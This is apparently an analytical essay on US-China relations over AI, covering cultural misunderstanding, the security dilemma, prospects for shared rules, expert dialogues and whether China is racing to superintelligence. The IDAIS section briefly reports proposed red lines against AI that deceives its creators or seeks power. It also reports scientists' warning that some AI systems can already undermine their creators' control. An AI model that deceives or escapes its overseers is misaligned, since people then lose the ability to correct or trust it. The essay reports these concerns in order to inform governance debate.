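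Western politicians and journalists have often described China's social credit system as a single score that a computer assigns to every citizen. Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues cite several scholars who reject this picture. These scholars describe separate schemes, many of them aimed at problems such as fraud and corruption in local government, and say that most of the actual scores come from financial institutions. Some note that democracies also have blacklists and widespread surveillance. Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues add that there were probably genuine reasons for concern about both the system as it was and what it might become.

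No national score for citizens has appeared since. Much of the system records whether companies obey regulations. Some cities did give residents points, but in December 2020 the central government told officials not to blacklist or punish people without a basis in law. The best-known sanction comes from the courts, which can stop people who ignore judgments against them from buying plane and high-speed rail tickets. That is harsh and liable to abuse, but it is far from an all-seeing algorithm. The authors were right about this misunderstanding, though it had some basis in official ambitions. The 2017 plan called for combining AI with blockchain, a kind of shared digital ledger, to build a "new type" of social credit system.

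Surveillance in Xinjiang fits their diagnosis much less well. The paper mentions the tracking of Uighur Muslims once, in a list of contentious uses of AI that also includes immigration control and criminal risk assessment in the United States. In 2019 Human Rights Watch examined a police app from the region and found that it flagged people for investigation over such things as unusual electricity use. That October, the United States put several Chinese surveillance and AI companies on the Entity List over Xinjiang. The UN human rights office concluded in 2022 that China's treatment of Uighurs and other Muslim groups there might amount to crimes against humanity, which Beijing denies. Foreigners became more distrustful as they learned more about the region, and further study of Chinese culture would not have reassured them.

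### East and West in opinion polls

Surveys give some idea of whether people in China and the United States want different things from AI. In a survey by the polling company Ipsos published in 2022, 78 per cent of respondents in China and 35 per cent in the United States agreed that AI products and services had more benefits than drawbacks. By 2024 the figures were 83 and 39 per cent. The Chinese respondents were internet users, and were more urban and educated than the country as a whole, but sampling alone is unlikely to explain such a wide gap.

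This doesn't mean that East and West have opposing values. In the 2022 survey, only 42 per cent of Japanese respondents agreed, which puts Japan much closer to the United States than to China. Western countries also differ from one another. Kostka, Steinacker and Meckel (2021), in *Between Security and Convenience*, found that acceptance of facial recognition was highest in China and lowest in Germany, with Britain and the United States in between.

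Chinese opinion also depends on what people have been allowed to learn. In *Information Control and Public Support for Social Credit Systems in China*, Xu, Kostka and Cao (2022) told some Chinese students that the authorities could use social credit for repression, and those students supported the system less. Part of an apparent cultural preference may therefore be an effect of censorship. This is a kind of misunderstanding, but it is between Chinese citizens and their own government, so exchanges between foreign scholars can do little about it.

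Some differences have philosophical roots. Sarah Bosscha, who compares European and Chinese AI legislation, told Gabbott that the largest gap is that Europe has no parallel to the Confucian value of harmony, often understood as a person's duty to help their community flourish. But Joseph Chan of the University of Hong Kong has argued that Confucianism can support human rights, and the Universal Declaration of Human Rights includes "duties to the community". The traditions differ in emphasis, but people in both can disagree about what a government may do, and neither tradition requires building the surveillance system in Xinjiang.

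### Yellow techno-peril

Kerry McInerney, a researcher at the same Cambridge centre as Ó hÉigeartaigh, looks for the source of American distrust in the language Americans use. In 2022 and 2023 she followed coverage of the "AI arms race" through daily news alerts, as part of her work for the AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of large technology companies. She then analysed how politicians, officers and journalists described China.

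McInerney finds that the AI contest between the United States and China is often presented as one between civilisations, an idea Samuel Huntington made famous in 1993. In 2023 an American air force general, Richard Moore, suggested that the United States would use military AI more ethically because it was a "Judeo-Christian society". The journalist Craig Smith traced China's advantage in data to Confucius, and wrote that Chinese citizens accept controls with a surprising "docility". Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues had noticed such language in 2019, when Kiron Skinner, the State Department's director of policy planning, called the rivalry "a fight with a really different civilization". Overlooking imperial Japan, Skinner added that China was America's first great-power competitor "that is not Caucasian".

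Japan is central to McInerney's argument. In the 1980s many Americans feared that Japanese technology would overtake their own, and the rhetoric was similar in tone to today's rhetoric about China, although Japan was a democracy and an ally. McInerney uses "Yellow techno-peril" to describe the combination of this fear with the older "Yellow Peril". She stresses the harm it does to people who have nothing to do with any government. In 1982 two men in Detroit killed Vincent Chin, a Chinese American, in an attack they linked to jobs lost to Japanese carmakers. From 2018 to 2022 the Justice Department ran a "China Initiative" against economic espionage. McInerney cites an *MIT Technology Review* investigation that found 88 per cent of those charged were of Chinese heritage.

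The Japanese case is good evidence that Americans can become alarmed about Asian technology without a hostile regime behind it. It is harder to tell how much of today's alarm has this cause. McInerney closely read articles she had selected as relevant, so her study shows that the language exists but not how common it is. She did not compare it with American talk about the Soviet Union, whose technology frightened Americans at least as much. Her study also leaves out Chinese writing, where civilisational language is easy to find. According to Farquharson's *China's AI Path and the Needham Question*, the Chinese scholar Huang Ping believes the AI contest will decide between a world of "universal values" and one of "plural civilisations".

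McInerney describes the Chinese government's violence against Uighurs as extensive and documented. She wants critics to explain such policies by politics and economics instead of attributing them to Chinese culture. An American could accept her argument and still regard the Chinese state as dangerous.

### A conflict over power

A sceptic in Washington or Beijing could accept every correction so far and still say that they miss the point. States can be enemies even if they understand each other perfectly and their philosophies don't clash, because each can hurt the other and neither can be sure what the other will do later. This is the security dilemma, in which steps one side takes to protect itself make the other less safe.

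Chinese complaints about American policy fit this account. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, written after the World AI Conference in Shanghai, says that export controls and Entity List designations had become the main grievance of the people its contributors spoke to. The most requested sign of goodwill was for Washington to take Chinese organizations off the list. These people objected to a policy whose purpose they understood, and did not think that Americans had misread Chinese ethics.

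Better understanding, including through more translated documents, could even worsen the conflict. In its 2017 plan, the State Council called for civilian and military researchers to share AI advances, and named command decisions, war-gaming and defence equipment among the uses. An American official who had associated Chinese AI with shopping apps and hospitals would become more cautious after reading an accurate translation of that passage. Likewise, a Chinese official who studied American debates closely would find people openly hoping to hold China back.

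Accurate knowledge can also calm people, for example by correcting a spending estimate that is ten times too high. Whether it calms or alarms them depends on the truth, and the 2020 paper gives no reason to expect that the truth will usually be reassuring. Its authors chose examples in which Western fears were exaggerated. A list that began with Xinjiang, or with China's military use of civilian research, would have suggested the opposite.

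Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues say a full discussion of power among states and companies is "beyond the scope" of their paper, and point instead to cases where networks of experts influenced governments. In a section on limitations, they acknowledge that power relations and political tensions probably create significant barriers "beyond problems of value differences and misunderstandings", and call for research on the limits of what academics can achieve.

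That acknowledgement affects the central claim, which compares misunderstanding only with disagreement over fundamentals. A conflict of interest may be neither. Two governments could agree on privacy, fairness and human dignity and still each want to control the technology that decides a war over Taiwan. The authors finished the paper in April 2020, two and a half years before the sweeping American chip controls. They may well have been right that people overrated philosophical differences as a cause of distrust, but distrust has grown since then, largely for reasons their comparison leaves out.

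## Can rivals agree on AI rules without sharing values?

Even if American and Chinese officials have good reasons to distrust each other, they might still agree on some rules for AI. Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues argued in 2020 that countries don't need to agree about every use of AI, and that people can often settle a practical question while still disagreeing about the principles behind it. They wanted academics to do much of the groundwork.

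### Deciding what needs a common rule

Countries can run their hospitals by different rules without doing each other much harm. Agreement matters more when one country's choices can hurt another, as with automated weapons, or when a company develops a system in one region and sells it in another. Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues leave the final list of such cases open. They think experts from several cultures have to decide together which issues need agreement, because that depends on how AI affects people in each place.

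States often give up the most by accepting a common rule in the cases that most need one. Leaving health care off the agenda doesn't make an agreement on weapons any easier. Governments also link separate issues. In July 2024, China suspended nuclear arms control talks with the United States to protest American arms sales to Taiwan. It could likewise tie cooperation on AI to the export controls it resents.

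### One rule, two sets of reasons

In an incompletely theorised agreement, people agree on a specific case without resolving their disagreement about underlying principles. The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein introduced the term in 1995. For example, people who think nature has value in itself and people who think a rare plant may one day yield a medicine can support the same law protecting endangered species.

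An overlapping consensus, the philosopher John Rawls's term, requires more. Each party supports the same norms for reasons from its own religion or philosophy, and so regards them as right and not merely convenient. Charles Taylor applied the idea to human rights. He thought Western philosophers and Buddhists could arrive at the same rights, even though Western philosophers have usually given humans a special place in the cosmos and Buddhists have not.

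In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi endorsed the rule that a person, never an AI system, must decide whether to use nuclear weapons. An American official might support it because the decision belongs to an elected president, who has to answer for it. A Chinese official might support it because the Communist Party insists on absolute command of the army, and a machine that could launch missiles would be outside that command. Both might fear a war started by faulty software. If they accept the rule without ever discussing democracy or party rule, they have an incompletely theorised agreement. They have an overlapping consensus if each also thinks the rule is right by the standards of their own political tradition.

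There is some evidence that Chinese leaders have their own reasons for wanting human control. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) quotes Xi's call to "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". MIRI, an American research institute that wants to stop the development of superintelligence, collected the quotations to show that China is willing to cooperate, so it had no reason to include any that suggested otherwise. But in a separate statement, the chair of the World Artificial Intelligence Conference (2026) in Shanghai also asked governments to ensure that "AI always remains under human control".

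Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues cite the treaty banning nuclear weapons as an agreement that would have been impossible if countries had first needed to agree on ethics. It is a poor example because no nuclear-armed state has joined it. The Non-Proliferation Treaty would have been a better one, since the United States and the Soviet Union signed it in 1968 and China joined in 1992.

### Too thin, or too fragile?

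Pak-Hang Wong, a philosopher of technology, had objected in 2009 that norms with different justifications risk becoming too thin to have any moral content. The nuclear rule illustrates the problem. Suppose an AI system warns a president that missiles are on the way and that there are six minutes to respond. The president gives the order but cannot check the warning. Whether a human controlled the decision depends on what the rule is for. If its purpose is to keep authority with the president or the party, the procedure is acceptable. If it is to prevent an accidental war, the procedure probably isn't. An unforeseen case like this brings back the disagreement that the two sides had avoided.

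Adding detail also has a drawback. *Interventions at the end of life*, an article that applies Rawls's idea to medical ethics, mentions the worry that shared ground becomes specific only when someone brings in contested commitments without saying so.

In 2006 Johnny Søraker considered a related objection, that such agreements may be fragile because they have too little support. Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues adopt his answer that a norm supported by several philosophies should be more robust than one that depends on a single philosophy, since it can survive if any one justification fails. They agree with Wong that it would be worrying if the parties' reasons had little moral content, or if one culture used practical arguments to force its values on another. But Taylor's account of human rights persuades them that a better kind of agreement is possible.

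This answer works for a single society, or for a norm with many supporters. It is much weaker for a bargain between two rivals, because either can end it by leaving. Suppose each government has a 90 per cent chance of still accepting its reason for the agreement in ten years. If both rely on the same reason and would give it up together, the agreement has a 90 per cent chance of lasting. If they rely on different reasons that can fail independently, the chance falls to 0.9 × 0.9, or 81 per cent, so variety makes the agreement more fragile. Variety helps only when each government has several reasons of its own. With two independent reasons each, both governments have a 99 per cent chance of staying, and the agreement has about a 98 per cent chance of lasting.

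The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, in which Washington and Moscow limited their missile defences, is an example. The United States withdrew in 2002, when its officials had come to worry more about missiles from countries such as North Korea than about an arms race with Russia. The treaty ended even though Russia still had reasons to keep it.

Rawls would probably have called such a treaty a *modus vivendi*, his term for a truce that each side keeps only while the balance of interests favours doing so. His standard example was a treaty between two states with conflicting aims. Some American support for AI talks with China is conditional in the same way. In *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026), former officials say that safety talks would give Washington valuable insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. This reason for holding talks is hardly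 one that Beijing could share, and it would disappear if the talks stopped yielding information.

Human rights are a less reassuring precedent for AI rules than *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* suggests. The paper offers as an inspiration the Universal Declaration of 1948, which had no binding force but was followed by binding covenants. Of the two covenants, however, the United States has ratified only the one on civil and political rights, and China only the one on economic and social rights. An article in the Carnegie Council's *The Validity of a Cultural Approach to Human Rights* (1996) observed that cultures often differ more over which rights come first than over what the rights are. Here the difference in priorities was enough to keep the two governments from binding themselves to the same list.

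The reply rebuts the claim that a rule without shared foundations must be empty. People can write a detailed rule without saying why they want it, as arms control negotiators did when they counted launchers. But the reply doesn't show that such a rule will last between two powers.

In many AI agreements, governments agree on abstract words and leave the practice open, which is the opposite of what Sunstein described. In February 2026 the United States, China and 84 other countries endorsed a declaration in New Delhi in favour of "secure, trustworthy and robust AI". It contained no concrete commitments, according to Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges 'secure, trustworthy' AI but offers no binding steps* (2026). Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues were encouraged by a similar overlap between the Beijing AI Principles of 2019 and Western lists, which all mention privacy, dignity and fairness, but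 they warned that countries may interpret the same principles differently. By their own argument, agreement on a specific practice would have been much better evidence.

### Culture as an excuse

Wong returned to the subject in *Cultural Differences as Excuses?* (2020), published in the same special issue as the Cambridge and Beijing paper. Aggarwal's *Introduction to the Special Issue on Intercultural Digital Ethics* (2020) presents Wong's paper as a commentary on proposals to govern AI through human rights; it is not a reply to the Cambridge and Beijing paper. Wong thinks human rights can provide a useful global framework but that their defenders have neglected culture. A government can deflect criticism by claiming that its people don't care about privacy, or that their culture values a strong state more.

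Leaving room for regional variation is difficult because somebody has to decide what a culture requires, and governments usually claim that role. The Chinese governance principles that Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues quote with approval ask for "full respect for each country's principles and practices". China Daily reported that in 2026 Chinese scientific associations called for AI that upholds common human values and respects differences in "social systems and development paths". One-party rule is part of what Beijing means by a social system. Censorship also shapes Chinese opinion, so official accounts of what the public wants deserve some suspicion.

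Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues warn against one or two nations imposing their values on the world, but they give no test for telling a real cultural preference from a government's excuse. Human rights could be that test, although Western governments would not necessarily pass it. Risse, in *A Commentary on Why Global AI Governance is Failing Human Rights*, argues that none of the three main regulatory systems (American, Chinese and European) genuinely serves human rights.

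Differences in values are a smaller problem for rules against catastrophes such as engineered pandemics, which no government defends on cultural grounds. Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues suggest that avoiding threats to safety may be an easier starting point, since every culture values it. Rivals can still agree on a danger but reject each other's remedies. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, head of the American company Anthropic, proposed a worldwide "pacing" of the most advanced AI with China's cooperation. An analyst quoted in The News International's *Does China agrees with US AI safety fears?* (2026) replied that China was "definitely not receptive" to a pause that American companies had shaped.

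### Experts who changed policy

Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues address the objection that powerful states and companies may ignore what academics agree on. They answer it with two historical cases of what the political scientist Peter Haas called an epistemic community, a network of experts whose shared understanding of a problem shapes policy.

American scientists and strategists developed the main ideas of arms control around 1960 and discussed them with Soviet colleagues, sometimes at the Pugwash conferences, a series of meetings between scientists from both blocs. Ó hÉigeartaigh mentioned the conferences to Gabbott as an example of scientists continuing to talk when trust between their governments seemed far away. One of the ideas was that building a defence against missiles may make war more likely, because neither side gains by striking first if each can destroy the other regardless.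 The Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, rejected this reasoning in 1967, but his government signed the treaty limiting missile defences in 1972. Experts probably helped to change minds in Moscow, but Soviet leaders also had reason to fear an American defence programme that they would struggle to match.

The ozone case began in 1974, when two chemists warned that chlorofluorocarbons, gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, could destroy the ozone layer, which blocks ultraviolet light. Haas found that experts in governments and at the United Nations who accepted the warning did much to bring about the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which restricted the gases. It helped that a few companies made most of the chlorofluorocarbons and that the largest, DuPont, expected to sell substitutes. China joined only in 1991, after richer countries had set up a fund to help poorer ones pay for the change.

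AI resembles arms control in that both sides fear accidents and their leading scientists know one another. In most other respects the comparison is discouraging:

- Satellites could count missile silos, whereas nobody can see from orbit what an AI model is able to do.
- Chemists could measure the ozone layer. AI scientists still disagree about how likely people are to lose control of advanced systems, and a United Nations panel warned in July 2026 that by the time the evidence is clear it may be too late to act, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026).
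- DuPont could replace one product with another, while AI companies have no harmless substitute for their most capable models.
- Both earlier communities needed more than ten years to get from an idea to a treaty. AI systems now change substantially within months.

The 2020 paper also cites campaigns inside single countries. In 2018 more than 4,000 Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse footage, and Google did not renew its contract. The Pentagon continued the project with other companies, and in 2025 Google dropped its pledge not to develop AI for weapons. A group of 52 European experts had a more lasting effect, because their work fed into the plans that became the European Union's AI Act. But those experts were advising their own side, so they did not have to persuade a rival.

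An international community of AI experts has grown since then. More than 100 of them contributed to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), and 29 nations nominated advisers. China backed the report and the United States declined to, according to the newsletter Equitable Futures' *Disappointed But Not Surprised* (2026). In October 2026, about 400 researchers called for an international body to enforce safety standards (Reuters, *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards*, 2026). Governments don't necessarily share the experts' priorities. More than 1,500 groups and individuals sent written submissions before a United Nations meeting on AI in July 2026. Most kinds of contributor ranked safety first, but governments ranked capacity-building first, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China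 divide*.

### What became of the recommendations

Joint research agendas have done well. Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues wanted scholars to compare hopes and fears about AI across cultures, study its effects on developing countries, and work out how to share research and data on safety. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) describes the effort closest to the last of these. More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed after a meeting in May, including employees of the American companies OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind and the Chinese companies Alibaba, Huawei and ByteDance. They set priorities for assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, controlling them after release and preparing society for failures. They took part as individuals and did not commit their employers to anything. Agreeing on what to study is also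 much easier than studying it together, and the Singapore agenda has little to do with the comparison of ethical traditions that came first in the 2020 paper.

Translation has also improved, largely because of a few dedicated people. The paper praised Jeffrey Ding, who translates Chinese writing on AI, and Brian Tse, who had translated OpenAI's charter into Chinese. Tse now works at Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation whose newsletter explains Chinese AI policy in English. In 2025 Concordia AI's *Special Edition* covered the World AI Conference in detail, including a warning that AI might improve itself beyond human control, given by an expert who had briefed China's Politburo. Such material was very hard to find in English in 2017. Machine translation has made access easier still, but readers need to know which documents matter.

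The paper proposed that major conferences alternate between continents. It welcomed plans for leading machine-learning conferences to meet in Ethiopia in 2020 and Seoul in 2021, but the pandemic moved both online. The conference planned for Ethiopia met in Rwanda in 2023 and Singapore in 2025. The main American AI association held its annual conference in Singapore in January 2026, and the conference on AI, ethics and society, which the paper had singled out for its ties to the United States, has since met in Oxford and Madrid. Much of this is in line with the proposal, but it has done less for contact with China. The International Conference on Machine Learning, which met in Beijing in 2014, has not returned to the mainland.

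The paper's proposals on exchanges and visas have fared worst. It called for joint programmes for doctoral students and young researchers, and for simpler visas. On 29 May 2020, two weeks after it appeared, President Trump barred Chinese graduate students and researchers with ties to institutions that Washington linked to China's military, and President Biden kept the ban. The number of Chinese students in the United States fell from about 370,000 in 2019–20 to about 266,000 in 2024–25, according to the Institute of International Education. In a 2021 survey of nearly 2,000 scientists, which Gabbott cites, more than 42 per cent of those of Chinese descent in the United States felt that the government had racially profiled them. In 2025 *The Wall Street Journal* reported that Chinese authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States.

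### How much can academics do?

Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues placed their hope in universities because academics can talk more openly than officials or company staff, and can work together even if each strongly criticises the other's government. But a Chinese professor who strongly criticises the Chinese government takes a much greater risk than an American professor who criticises the US government, so the conversation is less equal than this argument suggests. Joint publications are one way to check how much academics from the two countries have cooperated.

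Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) report in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* that American and Chinese AI researchers publish together more than those of any other two countries. In AI safety, China overtook Britain as the Americans' most frequent foreign partner in 2017, the same year American fears of China's plan took hold, and has kept that place. Yet a large majority of American papers on AI safety have no foreign co-author. The two countries also have so many researchers that one would expect many joint papers even without a special willingness to cooperate.

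A more serious limit is that the data stop at about the time of the sweeping chip controls, because Bucknall and colleagues left out the incomplete figures for 2023 and 2024. We therefore cannot use them to judge how cooperation fared afterwards. Gabbott, citing Stanford University's AI index for 2022, notes that joint papers across AI as a whole had already become less common as tensions rose.

The most ambitious attempt to build an epistemic community is a series of meetings called the International Dialogues on AI Safety, or IDAIS. Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, both winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, started it in 2023 with Stuart Russell of Berkeley and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua University. Yi Zeng, a co-author of the 2020 paper, signed the first three statements. The participants have issued a statement at each of their five meetings:

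| Meeting | Main proposal |
|---|---|
| Near Oxford, October 2023 | Coordinated global action on safety research and governance |
| Beijing, March 2024 | Red lines, including bans on AI that copies or improves itself autonomously, seeks power or deceives its creators |
| Venice, September 2024 | AI safety as a global public good, with emergency agreements and research on verification |
| Shanghai, July 2025 | Red lines that outsiders can verify, with an international body to coordinate standards |
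| London, April 2026 | Joint prevention of AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological misuse |

The statements have become more practical. In London the scientists asked for testing before release, delays for models with dangerous cyber abilities, and mandatory screening of synthetic DNA orders. They called for a legal compact to replace purely voluntary promises, and said the United States and China had a particular responsibility to coordinate. Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) highlights the warning that criminals and other groups with few resources could gain some state-level cyber capabilities within a year. That threat is a promising basis for an incompletely theorised agreement, because Washington and Beijing can both fear such attackers without agreeing about anything else.

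Evidence of influence is harder to find. The scientists met senior Chinese officials in Beijing and Shanghai, and in 2024 the officials "expressed enthusiasm" about the red lines, according to IDAIS's own account. None of the five meetings took place in the United States. The red lines also failed to restrain developers. Sixteen months after the scientists proposed banning systems that deceive their creators, they declared in Shanghai that some AI systems could already undermine their creators' control and tended to do so. In September 2026, five months after the London meeting, the US and Chinese governments proposed to notify each other of serious AI incidents (Lim and Kok, 2026, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*). The scientists may have helped to make that idea respectable, but the timing alone doesn't prove it.

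Three current or former leaders of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, where Zeng worked when the 2020 paper appeared, signed the red lines statement in March 2024. In March 2025 the US Commerce Department penalised the Academy by putting it on the Entity List in a batch of about 80 organisations, most of them Chinese, citing support for China's military modernisation. The Academy denied the charge.

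The listing is likely to discourage Americans from talking to the Academy's staff or writing papers with them, though it forbids neither. As Bucknall and colleagues explain, national guidelines may ask academics to check potential partners against sanctions lists, and a cautious university may avoid a listed one. American officials had an argument for the listing, since Beijing openly wants civilian laboratories to share advances with the army. But a laboratory that trains large AI models is also where an outside scientist would look for colleagues who understand how such models fail. Restricting such a laboratory for its military value therefore makes it harder to reach the people the 2020 paper hoped to bring together.

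## Is China racing to build superintelligence?

American officials restrict laboratories such as the Beijing Academy partly because of what they believe China wants from AI. Weakening China's best laboratories could be worth some damage to safety research if Beijing is trying to reach superintelligence first. But if it mainly wants more productive factories and hospitals, the only remaining reason to weaken them is concern about China's army.

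People in this debate use "China" to mean either the Communist Party's leaders or the companies that build AI models, and the supposed goal is either AGI or superintelligence. A company can pursue AGI while its government pays little attention, and a government can want AGI for its economy without expecting a system that would let it dominate every rival.

### What Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke claim

Ó hÉigeartaigh made the general case in *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, a chapter that circulated in 2025 and appeared in a Springer book on AI in 2026. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* quotes his point that "A race needs at least two competitors trying to win." Rendall and colleagues quote his most precise statement, which concludes that the story of China racing the United States to superintelligence, hoping to use it to secure lasting geopolitical dominance, "is almost entirely constructed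 and promoted by US-associated actors".

This claim is about who tells the story of a race, so it could be true even if China were racing in secret. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke give evidence about China itself in an article for The Wire China. They report that most of China's influential policy advisers doubt that AGI is near and see today's methods as a promising step that will probably fall short. China's top leaders have not made AGI a national priority, and it is unclear whether they want it. They want the use of AI to drive growth, so that the economy depends less on cheap exports.

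In 2024 the Chinese companies Zhipu and DeepSeek released models that Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke consider a match for the best Western ones. Beijing then put more effort into spreading AI through the economy, whereas a government keen to win a race might have poured money into its leading laboratories. They found no sign of a major investment in anything like a Manhattan Project. They add that a 2024 Party resolution on reform led to a law promising private companies stronger rights, which they read as a possible move away from state-led innovation.

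*China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence* qualifies its claim, saying that China "does not appear" to be racing and is not doing so "presently". But its title also rules out a race to AGI, while the chapter disputes only a race to superintelligence and dominance. AGI is the nearer goal and the easier one to sell, so new evidence could more easily overturn the article's claim.

### Plans and vocabulary

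China's main statement of AI strategy is the AI+ Initiative, which the State Council set out in detail in August 2025. According to Transformer, it never mentions AGI or superintelligence. It is modelled on the 2015 Internet+ campaign, and its most urgent aims are to strengthen the economy and cope with an ageing population. Its numerical targets are for use, with AI agents and smart devices to reach more than 70 per cent of key sectors by 2027 and more than 90 per cent by 2030. It sets no target for how capable the best Chinese model should be.

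Xi Jinping took the same position in Shanghai in July 2026. Xinhua's commentary on his speech describes AI as a new engine of growth that should be a "trusted tool" for humanity, and does not mention AGI. *面对AI时代之问 习近平以三喻作答* (2026), published by the state broadcaster's website 央视网, explains his comparison of AI to a legendary fast horse that must also run steadily. Markets and the AI+ campaign are supposed to provide the speed, and laws and ethical rules the steadiness. A speech to foreign guests is weak evidence of private intentions, but the AI+ document, which contains instructions for Chinese officials, has the same priorities.

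The Five-Year Plan of March 2026 says that China will "explore development paths" for general AI. Transformer takes this as a sign that the government has not committed itself to any approach, which seems fair, since "explore" is a modest verb in a document full of targets. Still, being mentioned in the plan gives ministries and provinces a reason to fund such work. The Politburo, the Party's top policymaking body, had already told officials in April 2023 to attach importance to developing general AI.

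The Chinese term in these documents, 通用人工智能, makes them harder to interpret. It is the usual translation of AGI, but it more literally means "general-purpose artificial intelligence" and suggests a tool with many uses. The Politburo was speaking five months after the release of ChatGPT and may have meant systems of that kind. The plan's half-sentence is therefore poor evidence of a race. For the same reason, a Chinese official who never speaks of AGI in the American sense may still want very capable systems.

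Superintelligence has its own Chinese term, so official silence about it is more informative, though that silence is not complete. In January 2026 the *People's Daily*, the Party's newspaper, published a dialogue on why the world was paying attention to superintelligence, so Party editors evidently know the difference between the two ideas. The expert in the dialogue was Yi Zeng, a co-author of the 2020 paper, who now heads an institute for AI safety and governance in Beijing.

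China's ambitions for AI are large even without superintelligence. *Shooting the Suns* (Bequelin, 2026) places the current policy in a long tradition of treating science as a main driver of development and state-building. An editor's introduction to *China's AI Strategy*, an essay by the political economist Di Dongsheng, calls the leadership pragmatic but also describes Xi's belief that AI can fix the country's problems as "no less messianic" than the American pursuit of superintelligence.

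The Party also wants to stay in charge. The journalist Jim VandeHei (2026) reports in *Inside China's mind on AI* that Chinese officials concentrate on domestic uses of AI that they can monitor and steer. Puel (2026), in *La grande peur de Xi face à l'IA*, considers China's AI race inseparable from the Party's need to keep control. A party with this priority has good reason to fear a system that nobody can control. It would have equally good reason to fear an American system, so its concern for control doesn't tell us whether it would race or hold back if superintelligence seemed close.

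### Money and computing power

American companies spend far more on AI than Chinese ones. In February 2025 Alibaba promised to spend at least 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) on cloud computing and AI over three years, or about $18 billion a year. Microsoft planned to spend more than four times as much, about $80 billion, on AI data centres in its financial year to June 2025. Transformer illustrates the gap by comparing the roughly $2 billion that Zhipu had raised with the $13 billion that Microsoft alone had invested in OpenAI. That comparison exaggerates the difference, because Zhipu is a start-up and China's largest technology companies have much more money.

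State money does not close the spending gap. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* cites a Chinese government announcement of 1 trillion yuan for AI and robotics as a sign of Beijing's growing interest in the race. This appears to be the venture fund announced in March 2025, which was to raise the money over 20 years, partly from private investors, and would also cover fields such as quantum technology and hydrogen storage. Even if all the money went to AI, the fund would provide an average of 50 billion yuan a year, well under half the yearly amount that Alibaba alone had promised.

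Another argument concerns computing power, which developers need in enormous quantities to train the largest models. Transformer says that any serious state-led effort to build AGI at scale would require centralising it, and that the Chinese government has made no concerted move to do so. But Washington hasn't either, so by this test alone the United States is not racing, although its companies plainly are. The absence of a central project rules out a Chinese Manhattan Project on any visible scale, but not a race among Chinese companies.

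Rendall and colleagues point out that American policy has also been inconsistent. Washington has repeatedly loosened its export controls, for example by letting Nvidia sell its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions. A government would be unlikely to allow such sales to a rival if it were convinced that the first country to reach superintelligence would rule the world.

China's leading developers give away their models. The three most prominent releases of the summer of 2026, from Moonshot AI, DeepSeek and Zhipu, all came with full weights, according to Zhou Li's essay *从技术变革到全球治理* (2026), a survey of AI for a Chinese reading society. Sharing their work with American rivals makes little sense if these companies are pursuing a decisive strategic advantage. But it is a sensible way for companies that are slightly behind to win customers, and they might stop publishing if they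 took the lead.

### Companies that say they want AGI

The leaders of several Chinese AI companies say openly that they are trying to build AGI. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told a Chinese interviewer this in 2024, and apparently repeated it to investors in May 2026, in a private meeting whose transcript leaked. In *How China Thinks About AI*, the journalist Derek Thompson (2026) cites the leak as one reason experts who had insisted that China did not believe in AGI were becoming less certain. Another is the growing number of Chinese papers on "L5" AI, a system that could govern its own improvement without human help.

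Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute, an economics think tank in Washington, told Thompson that Chinese companies take AGI and self-improving AI more seriously than most people believe. He called himself an outlier. He noted that DeepSeek and Moonshot both name AGI as their goal, and that other companies talk about self-improvement on calls with investors. He thinks they see themselves as fast followers who can leave the hard problems of alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) and security to the Americans and then build on the results.

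Alibaba went further in September 2025, when its chief executive, Eddie Wu, made superintelligence the company's goal. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace was sceptical, telling NBC News, "In reality, they're selling cloud services" (*China is starting to talk about AI superintelligence*, 2025). But CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, described the announcement as a challenge to the common view that China cares only about practical applications.

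Sheehan's scepticism is reasonable, but OpenAI and Microsoft also have something to sell. If Alibaba's grand goal is advertising, the same goal from an American company is no better evidence. For both countries, spending is better evidence of intent than speeches, and by that measure the Americans are more serious. Most of the journalism that doubts a Chinese race, including the Transformer and Thompson articles, features Sheehan's views, so the agreement among these articles is less independent than it looks.

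By the second half of 2026 the talk had become more specific. Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist has called recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, "a very plain idea". *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), a survey of Chinese opinion posted on the forum LessWrong, includes both remarks. In June, *China races against US for AI’s holy grail* (Vincent Chow, 2026), an article in the *South China Morning Post*, had reported that Chinese developers were trying to catch up with Anthropic in recursive self-improvement.

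jacquesthibs had the impression that Chinese companies now believe in AGI but not in superintelligence. This would fit the Cambridge position, but it is less reassuring than it seems, because a company that automates its own research to save money could set off an intelligence explosion without believing in one.

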